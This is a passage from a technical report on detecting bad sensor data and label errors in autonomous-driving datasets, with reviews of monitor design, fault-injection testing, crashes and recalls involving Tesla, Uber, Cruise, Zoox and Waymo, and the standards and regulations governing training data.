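Fong and colleagues describe how the nuScenes team checked timing and calibration by eye, comparing projected lidar points with the outlines of objects in the images. The team judged timing from objects that were moving relative to the car and calibration from objects that were still relative to it. A late image does not displace a still object, so a mismatch on one points to calibration. If still objects match and moving ones don't, the timing is wrong.

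How well the timing check works depends on how fast objects move across the image. In 15 milliseconds, the team's limit, a car crossing the road 20 meters ahead at 10 meters per second moves 15 centimeters, or about 9 pixels in the image. A pedestrian at the same distance moves about 1 pixel, too little to judge by eye. Small errors are also hard to see in the calibration check, since a camera turned by a tenth of a degree shifts the points by only about 2 pixels.

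Lidar and camera data can disagree even when neither is wrong, because the sensors sit in different places on the car. For example, the lidar can reach part of a wall that a parked van hides from the camera, and those wall points land on the van when they are projected into the image. A person can recognize this, but an automatic check has to allow for it.

The team checked the labels in the 3D viewer that the labelers had used. Reviewers checked each object's size and class once, because these don't change during a scene, and its position, heading and attributes in every keyframe.

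The team then ran semi-automatic checks for vehicles whose front was not one of the short sides, objects with missing attributes, and objects of unusual size or in unusual places. People corrected the errors by hand. Construction vehicles had the most irregular sizes, so an outlier was not necessarily an error. This kind of search also misses errors that look normal. The Ford pickup whose label was 2.72 meters tall because of its antenna might not stand out among trucks. A search for outliers also would not find an error that most boxes share, although Justo Miro and colleagues found some of those by requiring each object to follow a physically possible path.

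### Searching for label errors with a detector

Few teams can recheck every labeled box by hand, so they use software to flag suspicious ones. The software usually runs a detector on the labeled data and lists the detections that have no matching label. Each one is an error by either the detector or the labeler, and reviewers decide which. The software's main job is to rank the list so that reviewers see likely label errors first.

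*LMD* ranks lidar detections to find label errors, using information about how the detector produced each box. A lidar detector usually produces many overlapping candidate boxes for one object and keeps the best. LMD calculates 90 features, including the number of candidates and the spread of their scores, and learns from them to predict how well the final box fits a real object. On nuScenes, reviewers confirmed label errors in 43 of the 100 top-ranked detections. They found errors in only 6 of the 100 detections ranked highest by the detector's own confidence, and in 3 of 100 chosen at random.

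These figures measure precision. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) points out that reviewers can't measure recall in this way, because nobody knows the total number of errors. Its method ranks detections by training loss, a measure of how much the network's output differs from the label.

The relabeled datasets that Penquitt and colleagues published in 2026 provide an estimate of that total. The table gives precision and recall for five search methods. ObjectLab scores the quality of each label by comparing labels with detections, and MetaDetect is the image-based method that *LMD* extends.

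| Search method | KITTI, precision | KITTI, recall | Cityscapes, precision | Cityscapes, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every unmatched detection | 1.8% | 100.0% | 1.5% | 99.6% |
| Rank by detector confidence | 56.6% | 62.3% | 28.1% | 43.8% |
| ObjectLab | 41.0% | 33.5% | 24.0% | 38.8% |
| MetaDetect | 51.2% | 15.9% | 24.1% | 33.5% |
| Loss inspection | 21.3% | 24.8% | 18.9% | 41.5% |

Ranking by confidence worked best, the opposite of the *LMD* result. The detectors may explain the difference, since Penquitt and colleagues used Grounding DINO, which had not learned to overlook the objects that a dataset's labelers tended to skip. Loss inspection needs a different type of detector, so its scores are not directly comparable.

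The KITTI figures are too favorable, because most of the "missing" objects there lie in regions that the labelers skipped on purpose. On Cityscapes, the best method would find about 3,400 of 7,700 errors, and reviewers would have to check roughly 12,000 boxes to confirm them. That would take 260 hours at 78 seconds a box, the time careful checking took in the earlier KITTI audit. In practice the results would probably be a little worse, because Penquitt and colleagues used the correct answers to choose each method's cutoff.

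No ranking can find an unlabeled object that the detector also missed. In the 2025 audit of KITTI pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues counted 330 missing or badly placed labels under one set of rules. One detector's boxes covered 186 of them and another's covered 260. When the count included smaller pedestrians, up to 66 percent of the errors went undetected.

### Consistency over time

A real object keeps its size and moves smoothly, while a false detection often flickers or changes shape. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) presents Fixy, a system that uses this difference. It learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are common for each class. It then links detections from frame to frame and gives each linked series, or track, the score

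score = average of ln(probability) over the track's measurements

For example, a detector might find an unlabeled truck in two frames. If the two box volumes have probabilities of 0.37 and 0.39 and the speed between them has a probability of 0.21, the score is the average of their natural logs, (−0.99 − 0.94 − 1.56) ÷ 3 = −1.17. A high score for an unlabeled track suggests that the labelers missed a real object.

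On public recordings from Lyft, 69 percent of Fixy's top ten suggestions were labels that were really missing, compared with 32 to 39 percent for a handwritten consistency rule. The team found missing labels in 32 of the 46 scenes, although a labeling company had already vetted them. To measure recall, the team exhaustively searched one 15-second scene from its own recordings and found 24 missing tracks. Fixy had listed 18 of them, a recall of 75 percent. With only 24 tracks, the true recall could be anywhere from about 55 to 88 percent, even if that scene was typical. Fixy also found a motorcycle that an internal audit had missed, which was close to the car and visible for less than a second.

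The same approach can find detector errors without any labels. Simple rules flag a detection that has no counterpart in nearby frames, one that rapidly appears and disappears, and three boxes that overlap. After removing the errors the rules caught, the team confirmed that 82 percent of Fixy's top ten suggestions were errors, compared with 42 percent when it picked detections by uncertainty. Some of the errors had a confidence of 95 percent. But a radar ghost that mirrors a walking pedestrian moves smoothly at a normal speed, so such a check could miss it.

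### Monitors on the vehicle

The simplest monitors run the log checks while the vehicle is driving. *AlphaTruck* describes software that detects corrupted data and low update rates before they disrupt a run. It also displays voltage, temperature and link quality, which help engineers trace an apparent driving error to a power, heat or communication fault. The small test vehicle used a watchdog timer that made it coast after 0.5 seconds without an image, until images resumed. The longest gap in any session, 1.04 seconds, triggered the watchdog. In other sessions the longest gap was as short as 0.4 seconds, so a much shorter limit would have made the vehicle coast more often.

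Possenti and colleagues recommend choosing a monitor based on the cause of the fault. They suggest checking timestamps and frame order for software faults, comparing sensors with each other for calibration faults (as in the miscalibration detectors described earlier), and giving each sensor a health score for dirt, weather and wear. They also note that a fusion network can hide the effect of a bad sensor without identifying the sensor.

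*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) reports on one such health score, which fell steadily as the researchers degraded images in twelve ways. For seven of these, the score gave a warning before the detector YOLOv8 reached a preset failure level. As defocus blur increased, however, the score fell but YOLOv8's accuracy did not decline steadily. Because a health score measures image quality, a team has to test separately whether an image is bad enough to harm detection.

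Flawed test data can also inflate a monitor's published accuracy. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) found leakage between the parts of WoodScape, a dataset used for detecting dirt on camera lenses, as well as imprecise labels. Networks trained on a much smaller, cleaned subset did about as well as those trained on the full dataset.

The noise-level networks of Morales and Habibi estimate how bad the data are, not only whether they are bad. For cameras, the researchers simulated blur, wrong exposure and noise. For radar, they weakened the signal relative to the noise in ten steps of 1 decibel, or about 21 percent each. Radar echoes fade with the fourth power of distance, so at the full 10 decibels, an object that the radar could just detect at 100 meters would be undetectable beyond 56 meters.

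The networks chose the exact level for 54 percent of the test data, but that average mostly reflects the images, which outnumbered the radar scans by almost five to one. They did much worse on radar, probably because neighboring levels differ little and the simulation added false points at random regardless of the level. Choosing a level one step too high would matter little in a car, so exact-match accuracy understates how useful the estimate could be. The camera training data left out night scenes, so a network trained on it might report a normal night image as badly underexposed.

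Another kind of monitor uses the detector's internal signals instead of the sensor data. These signals can change before the detector misses an object. Earlier lidar monitors of this kind used one frame at a time. *TRIM* (2026) tracks the signals across frames without any change to the detector, and on nuScenes it distinguished failures better than an otherwise matched single-frame monitor. Such a monitor can warn of a problem without identifying the cause, so it may not show which sensor the car should stop using.

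### Testing monitors with injected faults

Real sensor faults are rare, and recordings seldom show when a fault began, so researchers add artificial faults to good recordings. A toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released in November 2026 has 94 routines for adding faults, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Faults that vary in strength can be set to mild, moderate, severe or extreme. The toolkit applies each fault to an unbroken run of frames, called a burst, and records the fault's type and severity and the part affected for every frame. Gradual faults, such as an aging laser, can worsen in steps during the recording.

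Because engineers know exactly where each fault starts, they can measure how long a monitor takes to raise an alarm and which faults it misses. They can also compare two monitors on the same data.

The severity levels are not calibrated against damaged sensors, so "severe" mud may be more or less than a real car collects. Possenti and colleagues say the results should count as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. The mildest timing fault delays a camera or lidar by a whole frame, 100 milliseconds, so the tests leave out the smaller offsets common in practice. The toolkit handles each sensor separately, so an engineer who wants rain to affect all of them at once has to coordinate the faults.

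Injected faults can also leave traces that real ones don't. The false lidar points in this toolkit have no valid laser number or time, so that users can find them again. A network that receives those two fields could learn to detect the invalid values instead of the fault. Injection also cannot show how common a fault is on the road, because the engineer decides when it occurs.

Testing a complete driving system shows how a fault affects the vehicle's behavior. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents FADE, which injects camera and lidar faults into such systems in simulation. Trying every combination of settings would take too long, so FADE uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next settings as it searches for faults that cause safety violations.

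### The false-alarm problem

If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of good frames and the sensor records ten frames a second, the monitor raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds.

The usual remedy is to wait until several frames in a row are flagged. If the errors were independent, five in a row would have a probability of 0.01⁵, and a false alarm would occur about once in 280,000 hours. Waiting for five frames takes about half a second, during which a car at 30 meters per second travels 15 meters.

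But false alarms tend to come in runs, because whatever confuses the monitor, such as low sun or a truck blocking the lidar, lasts longer than one frame. If q is the chance that a falsely flagged frame is followed by another, then

false alarms per hour = 36,000 × 0.01 × (1 − q) × q⁴

| Chance that the next frame is also flagged | Separate runs per hour | Runs of at least 5 frames | Runs of at least 20 frames |
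|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 356 | 0.000004 | practically 0 |
| 50% | 180 | 11 | 0.0003 |
| 90% | 36 | 24 | 5 |

In the last row, waiting for five frames still leaves 24 false alarms an hour. Waiting for 20 frames leaves five an hour, but the car travels 60 meters in that time. If the sensor fails once in 1,000 hours, the five-frame rule produces 24,000 false alarms for each real one.

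A long wait also delays the response to real faults, and the delay grows when the monitor misses bad frames. If it flags 90 percent of them, getting five flags in a row takes seven frames on average. If it flags half, this takes 62 frames, or more than six seconds. A rule such as four out of the last five frames tolerates an occasional miss but lets through more false alarms. Calibration monitors have less of this problem because a turned camera stays turned, so they can average over minutes.

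The right threshold also depends on what the alarm triggers. Briefly giving a sensor less weight does little harm if the alarm was false, but an unnecessary stop on a highway is dangerous. A car can therefore use a low threshold for reducing a sensor's weight and a much higher one for stopping.

### What a car can do about a bad sensor

*REVIVE* (2026) describes software that tries to restore the image from a camera that a vandal has covered. If the software has low confidence in the restored image, the car should fall back on its other sensors, drive in a restricted mode or make a safe stop. Relying on the other sensors works only if the detector can still find objects without the bad one. BEVFusion found almost nothing without lidar.

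Slowing down helps when a sensor still works but at a shorter range. A car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 meters per second squared can stop within 100 meters from 29 meters per second. If fog has blinded the other sensors and a weakened radar detects objects only up to 56 meters away, the same car has to slow to about 21 meters per second (74 kilometers per hour).

After a sensor fails, the car still needs working sensors until it has stopped. Braking gently from 30 meters per second, at 3 meters per second squared, takes ten seconds and 150 meters. A car that stops in its lane on a highway may be hit from behind. To reach the shoulder, it has to check the lane beside it, and the failed sensor may be the one that covers that lane.

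The remaining option is to hand control to a person. If a driver needs five seconds to look up and take the wheel, the car travels 150 meters at highway speed. A robotaxi may have no driver. A remote operator would have to rely on the car's cameras, including any that have failed, and on a mobile connection that may be too slow to carry all their video.

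## Have bad sensor data caused crashes and recalls?

The clearest public cases in which bad sensor data may have contributed to crashes involve Tesla's driver-assistance system. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating crashes in which the system apparently failed to detect glare blinding the car's cameras and warn the driver in time. In most other well-known cases, the sensors recorded the hazard, but the software misread it or chose the wrong response.

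### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. As part of that change, the company added software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough.

NHTSA opened its inquiry into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026, when it closed the first phase, it had counted nine, one of them fatal. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), raises the concern that FSD fails to detect degraded visibility or to warn the driver properly. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes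 in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In these crashes, the images were poor, the monitor didn't respond in time, and the detector missed a vehicle. It is unclear from the summary whether that vehicle was still visible in the images. A better network might have detected it if it was, but if glare or dust had hidden it completely, only another type of sensor, a lower speed or an earlier warning could have helped.

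Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla said in 2025 that "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The name suggests that the network uses the image sensor's raw values, which could preserve detail that image processing discards but can't recover anything from a saturated pixel.

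The second phase, an engineering analysis, covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated monitors, and is looking at six more crashes. In July 2026 it sent Tesla 24 requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Among other things, NHTSA asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether this caused the system to miss more real cases. A stricter alarm threshold usually has that effect.

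The agency also wants everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of driving on cameras alone. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the requests, including the one for data on each crash. As of early December 2026, the public file showed no recall or closing decision. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but opening one does not mean the agency has found a defect.

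### Heavy smoke and a Zoox robotaxi

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke, where firefighters had not yet put out cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with a remote operator's guidance. Nobody was hurt. Zoox described the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). It recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles and replaced it on July 15.

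Smoke scatters light much as fog does, so the cameras and lidars probably recorded less of the scene than usual. That makes this a data problem, although Zoox reports no sensor fault. Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which covers both failing to recognize the smoke and failing to act on it. The form's field for the cause is blank, although Zoox writes that it spent more than two weeks investigating the root cause.

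As a remedy, Zoox changed the software but not the sensors, so it presumably believes the existing sensors record enough to recognize heavy smoke. It also restricted driving near active fires as an interim measure. The vehicle must have detected something before it braked, but the filing doesn't specify what it was, which sensor detected it or how far away it was.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg on March 18, 2018, is much better documented. An Uber test car hit her at night as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own cameras, lidar, radars and software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published a timeline of what the software had computed.

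| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other object (from lidar) | Nowhere, standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, standing still |
| 1.5 | Other object | Nowhere, partly in the car's path |
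| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The car was traveling at about 20 meters per second and was roughly 110 meters away when the radar first detected her. Braking at 6 meters per second squared, it could have stopped in 33 meters. Even 2.6 seconds before impact, it was still about 50 meters away.

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software kept changing how it classified her. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never identified her as steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

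The car's planning system then made things worse. Uber had programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The wait began 1.2 seconds before impact, so the car started to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 miles per hour.

Early in the investigation, the NTSB reported that Uber's data showed no faults in the self-driving system. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, which recognized the pedestrian 88 meters away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. If the simulation faithfully reproduced the recorded data, the sensor data were good enough to recognize the pedestrian at that distance.

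A sensor problem contributed indirectly to the collision. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and would probably have interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

The NTSB named the human operator's inattention, not bad sensor data, as the probable cause of the Uber crash. The operator had been looking at a phone instead of the road. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

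### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the robotaxi had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software therefore pulled over, when a frontal impact should have made it stay where it was. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible in a wide-angle side camera throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. The vehicle finally stopped because of an anomaly in its wheel speeds, not because it had recognized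 a pedestrian.

Cruise's software misread the collision as a minor side impact and pulled over, a sensible response to that kind of impact but a dangerous one with a person under the car. The sensor data were incomplete because a roof-mounted lidar cannot measure what is under its own vehicle, but one camera had recorded the information the software needed. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed how the software responds after a collision.

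Zoox reported a related weakness in its own vehicles in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). In rare cases, a stopped or very slow vehicle might lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. Zoox considered this loss of tracking highly unlikely while the vehicle is moving, and it relied on a separate system to detect impacts, the kind of system that gave the wrong result at Cruise.

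### Waymo's recalls over closed lanes

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 involve cars driving into areas closed off by signs, cones or police. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

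Waymo attributes the events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a misreading of the scene, and the filing doesn't establish whether one or both occurred in the Bay Area cars. It mentions no sensor fault, and its field for the cause is blank, as in the Zoox smoke filing. The new software addressed both possible problems and also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. All 3,871 vehicles had it by June 29.

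Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November Waymo still had no lasting fix. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company knew of no collisions or injuries from these events.

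A second November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car obeyed the officer, but then something briefly blocked its view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. A blocked view is a limit of the sensor rather than a fault, so the software has to keep the last instruction in memory, much as a tracker has to keep a record of a pedestrian who walks behind a van.

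Waymo's other recent recalls also concern how the cars responded more than the data they had. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company describes cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane and slowed down but did not stop. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus was still displaying its warning signals. By Waymo's own account, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, its "full sensor suite" for avoiding collisions and people had stayed fully functional in those cases. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the software update had worked, because most of the school-bus violations had happened after it.

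### How often robotaxis crash

A list of failures doesn't show how common they are. In November 2026, Fortune reported an analysis by Waymo of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The analysis found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

In its published studies, Waymo divides the number of crashes it has to report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, by the miles driven. The human crash rate used for comparison comes from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo adjusts that rate for the kinds of road and the neighborhoods its cars use, and raises it to account for injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

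If about a third of human injury crashes go unreported, removing the last adjustment would lower the 82 percent figure only to roughly 73 percent. Waymo chose the benchmark and supplies the mileage, but the crash reports are public, so outsiders can check part of the calculation. Deaths are harder to compare precisely because, at the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three in that distance.

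The analysis covers only Waymo's driverless cars, so it doesn't apply to Tesla's FSD, which has a human supervisor and different sensors. Tesla publishes its own safety comparisons, but Senator Markey's office (2026) released a letter to the head of NHTSA calling the analysis behind them "weak and misleading" and complaining of gaps in the agency's data.

A low crash rate also doesn't rule out the faults described above. Waymo's closed-lane events injured no one, so they don't count as injury crashes. The analysis compares only outcomes, so it can't show how many of the remaining crashes began with a bad image, a late sweep or a wrong calibration.

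### Why crashes are hard to trace to training data

To show that flawed training data caused a crash, an investigator would have to do four things:

1. Examine the recorded sensor data to see whether the hazard was visible.
2. Run the same version of the software on that recording to see where it failed.
3. Search the training data for similar scenes and check how many there are and whether their labels are right.
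4. Correct or add such scenes, retrain the network, and run the recording again.

Public records usually don't go back far enough to show whether bad sensor data contributed to a crash or recall. Companies keep the logs, and on a recall form they describe what the vehicle did and what will fix it, but they don't have to name the dataset used to train the network. Zoox and Waymo could leave the cause blank in their filings on smoke and construction zones and still complete the recalls. The absence of a sensor fault from a recall form is therefore weak evidence that there was none. A fault of 100 milliseconds in one sensor stream might not appear there even if the company had found it.

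Regulators can demand the logs, but getting them takes time. In a separate investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, NHTSA asked Tesla for video, controller-network files and data from event recorders, which store data from the seconds around a crash. The original deadline was January 19, 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) reports that a second extension moved it to March 9. NHTSA (2026) then extended the deadline for part of the response to April 13 because of the volume of data.

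Even a complete answer may not become public, because a company that considers material confidential can submit a full version to the agency and a redacted version for publication. The companies' own records can also be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that "internal data and labeling limitations" had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

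More is public about the Uber crash than about others, because the NTSB published the software's classifications second by second. But the report doesn't establish why the network kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. The training data may have contained too few people pushing bicycles at night, or their labels may have been inconsistent. The network might equally have had plenty of good examples and still failed on this one.

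Waymo's cars may also have trained on too few closed lanes, since difficult situations in construction zones were rare in the company's driving logs. The recall filings contain no information about training data that could confirm this.

In its July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for more detail than the recall forms contain. It requests the size of the training, validation and test sets behind two versions of the visibility monitor, and the number of examples in each set that show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks for counts of correct and false alarms, the alarm thresholds, and ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the monitor. The answers could reveal an obvious gap, such as a training set with almost no examples of dust.

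The counts alone wouldn't prove that the gap caused a crash, because the number of examples a detector needs isn't fixed. Fan and colleagues found how much late sensor data Zoox's detector needed by retraining and retesting it. Only Tesla has the data and the network to do the same for dust.

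## What must a developer show about its data?

NHTSA did not ask Tesla how many of its training examples show fog, glare or dust until after cars had crashed. A developer could collect such evidence before its cars reach the road, and four international standards describe parts of this work. All four are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The binding rules on automated driving leave most decisions about data to the developer.

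### One recording under four standards

Suppose a test car records a drive on a foggy evening. A firmware bug timestamps each lidar sweep 20 milliseconds late, the fog hides a cyclist from the camera, and a labeler misses the cyclist too.

The late timestamps fall under ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The standard distinguishes a fault (an abnormal condition), an error (a wrong value) and a failure (the end of an intended behavior). Here the bug is the fault and the 20-millisecond offset is the error. A failure occurs if the software can no longer match the lidar points to the image.

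The fog problem falls under ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the conditions. A new camera of the same type would not help, so the developer has to improve the detector, add another kind of sensor or keep the car off foggy roads. Some recordings fall under both standards. Possenti and colleagues note that combined faults often pair a broken part with bad conditions.

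The missing label falls under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles that covers the datasets used to train and test that AI. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, which applies to machine learning in any industry, adds measures of data quality such as completeness. If a second team finds 50 cyclists in the recording and the labels include 46 of them, the labels are 92 percent complete, and the developer still has to decide whether that is enough.

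### What the binding rules require

#### United Nations

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved two texts on fully automated driving. Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals, is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30, governments have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore take effect no earlier than late January 2027. The other text is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. Each country in that agreement has to write the regulation into its own law or explain why it can't.

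According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, record safety-relevant data in the vehicle, and keep monitoring the cars after launch. The automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The forum's minutes, collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), describe rules that rely more on a safety case than on fixed pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

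NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the six parts of the draft, and none of them is specifically about training data. Evidence about data would presumably go into the safety case, where the developer chooses the measures and limits.

An approval authority then has to judge that choice. The proposal that led to a UN working group on AI warned that authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. The group's drafts treat data management as a stage of development with its own risks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the group heard a presentation on ISO/PAS 8800 and asked for another year, until June 2027, to submit a formal document.

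#### European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route between two hubs, as well as automated valet parking. The regulation divides safety much as the ISO standards do. "Functional safety" concerns malfunctions, while "operational safety" concerns hazards that arise without a fault, including missed detections, fog, shadows and sunlight. The regulation's examples of critical scenarios include low sun glaring into the cameras.

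Manufacturers have to describe their sensors, their choice of test scenarios and their acceptance criteria. They also have to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable service. Because this limit applies to outcomes, manufacturers have to work out what it implies for the data.

The EU's AI Act (2024) is more specific about data, requiring high-risk systems to use datasets that are relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements apply to cars only indirectly. The act amended the vehicle safety rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) to make the Commission take these requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

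#### United States

The United States has no performance standard for automated driving. An agenda entry published by the Office of Management and Budget lists a future rule on assessing automated driving. The rule was still at the earliest stage, with a first request for public comment planned for October 2026. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for a performance standard.

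A company has to submit a safety case to NHTSA if it wants an exemption from existing vehicle standards, as Zoox did for its purpose-built robotaxi. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that applicants also have to supply extensive information on perception, software and hardware. But most robotaxis already meet the standards and need no exemption. NHTSA oversees those mainly through crash reports, investigations and recalls, after the cars are on the road.

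The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that a House panel advanced in February 2026, would require safety cases more widely. This requirement fits poorly with current law. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* notes that US vehicle standards must be "stated in objective terms" and that courts enforce this strictly. A requirement for "at least 10,000 labeled images" is objective, but meeting it proves little about safety. A requirement for "representative data" is more relevant to safety, but two inspectors could disagree about whether a dataset meets it.

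### A life cycle for datasets

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, tried to close this gap by turning ISO/PAS 8800 into requirements that somebody can check. They work at the chipmaker Qualcomm. Their life cycle, taken from the specification, has six stages:

1. Requirements: the team derives what the data must contain from the system's safety requirements and the conditions it will drive in.
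2. Design: the team decides what to record, what to simulate and how to separate training from test data.
3. Implementation: the team records, cleans and labels the data.
4. Verification: reviewers check that the dataset meets its written requirements.
5. Validation: reviewers check that the dataset suits its intended use.
6. Maintenance: the team watches for changes on the road and updates the data.

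A dataset can pass verification but fail validation. For example, 10,000 labeled images of sunny streets meet a requirement for 10,000 labeled images, but they don't suit a car that drives at night.

The specification names nine properties that a dataset should have: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence means that no information leaks between training and test data. Temporality concerns whether the data are still current.

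To find hazards in a dataset, Abbaspour and colleagues recommend four methods that engineers already use for machines.

| Method | How it works | Example for a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each requirement | No pedestrians at night |
| Fault tree analysis | Start from an accident and trace its possible causes | A car hits a pedestrian because the training data had too few |
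| Failure mode and effects analysis | Start from each part or step and ask how it could fail | A labeler skips half-hidden cyclists |
| STPA | Look for unsafe decisions in the whole process | A team releases a retrained network before anyone checks the new labels |

HAZOP and STPA suit the early stages because they can reveal hazards that nobody has listed, while fault trees need a known hazard to start from. All four methods depend on expert judgment, so a hazard that no expert thinks of is left out of the requirements.

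The paper's sample requirements are less convincing than its process. One sets a minimum of 10,000 fully labeled images, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 labeled fails. That check would catch a batch that never reached the labelers, but the paper doesn't derive the 10,000-image minimum from any hazard. Another requirement allows at most 70 percent of a labeled pedestrian to be hidden. A dataset with every pedestrian in plain view would therefore pass, while the hardest cases would count as failures. A requirement aimed at safety would instead set a minimum number of mostly hidden pedestrians.

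Abbaspour and colleagues also suggest "error guessing", in which engineers use their experience to think of likely mistakes, such as a network mistaking a shadow for an obstacle, and add real or simulated examples to the test data. Simulated shadows are good evidence only if they resemble real ones, and simulated fog has proved a poor guide to real fog.

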